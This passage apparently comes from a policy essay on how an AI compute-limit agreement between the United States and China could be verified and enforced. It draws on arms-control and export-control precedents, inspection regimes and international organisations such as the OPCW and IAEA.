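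Local governments would be a second weak point. They may have protected Li's business in Dalian, and they would have much more reason to protect a famous AI company. Inspections by the central government might help. During China's campaign against smog, some provinces under-reported emissions, and enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Beijing could send teams to large data centres too, since there would be far fewer of them than chemical plants.

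Companies would look for gaps in the rules even if officials were honest. A laboratory could train several models just below the limit and combine them afterwards. China's 2002 biological export rules addressed a similar trick by calling for special attention to combined orders of small fermenters. Enforcement gives less reason for confidence, since the authorities seem to have done little about Li for years.

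China's interests could also change. Access to foreign chips gives China a reason to keep an agreement while it needs them, but that reason weakens as Chinese manufacturers improve. American reactor technology likewise became less valuable to China once it could build its own reactors. An agreement that depended on one benefit might last only as long as China needed that benefit.

These weaknesses explain better than a general assumption of bad faith why the chemical rules worked reasonably well while illegal exports continued. They do not explain Chashma, because the national government supported that project. If China's leaders accepted a limit, the country's main problem would be enforcing it, but better regulators would make little difference if the leaders came to regret the limit.

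### Whose inspectors

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched the trucks that left it. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation 47% of the time. These organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

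The figures cover what governments agreed to and don't measure how well it worked, but they do show a difficulty for an agreement between only the United States and China. If the two followed past practice, each would send its own officials to the other's data centres. However, none of the seven Chinese cases put American government inspectors inside China, and Chinese companies need permission to accept a foreign government's visit about export controls. China's only experience in these cases is with international bodies such as the OPCW, the IAEA and the CTBTO.

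The Uppsala researchers also recommend an international organisation, modelled on the OPCW in how it deals with industry. Such an organisation would struggle to hire staff, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Funding would be a problem even without this pay gap. The OPCW has had to pause work because members did not pay.

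One proposal combines continuous remote monitoring with visits to the largest sites and to any site where the data look suspicious. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The need to make such an accusation is the main reason that nobody has ever used the chemical treaty's challenge inspections. China might like part of this proposal, because a fixed numerical trigger leaves inspectors less discretion. But it would also lose the chance to block an inspection through diplomacy, and its objections to the OPCW's investigations in Syria suggest that it would fight to keep that chance.

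Scher and colleagues would start more modestly, with confidence-building and transparency measures, and add limits later. The obvious precedent is China's declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. China files them regularly, which suggests it could start reporting on data centres fairly quickly. But the convention's members never managed to add inspections, and an AI agreement that began with unverified declarations could also end up without them.
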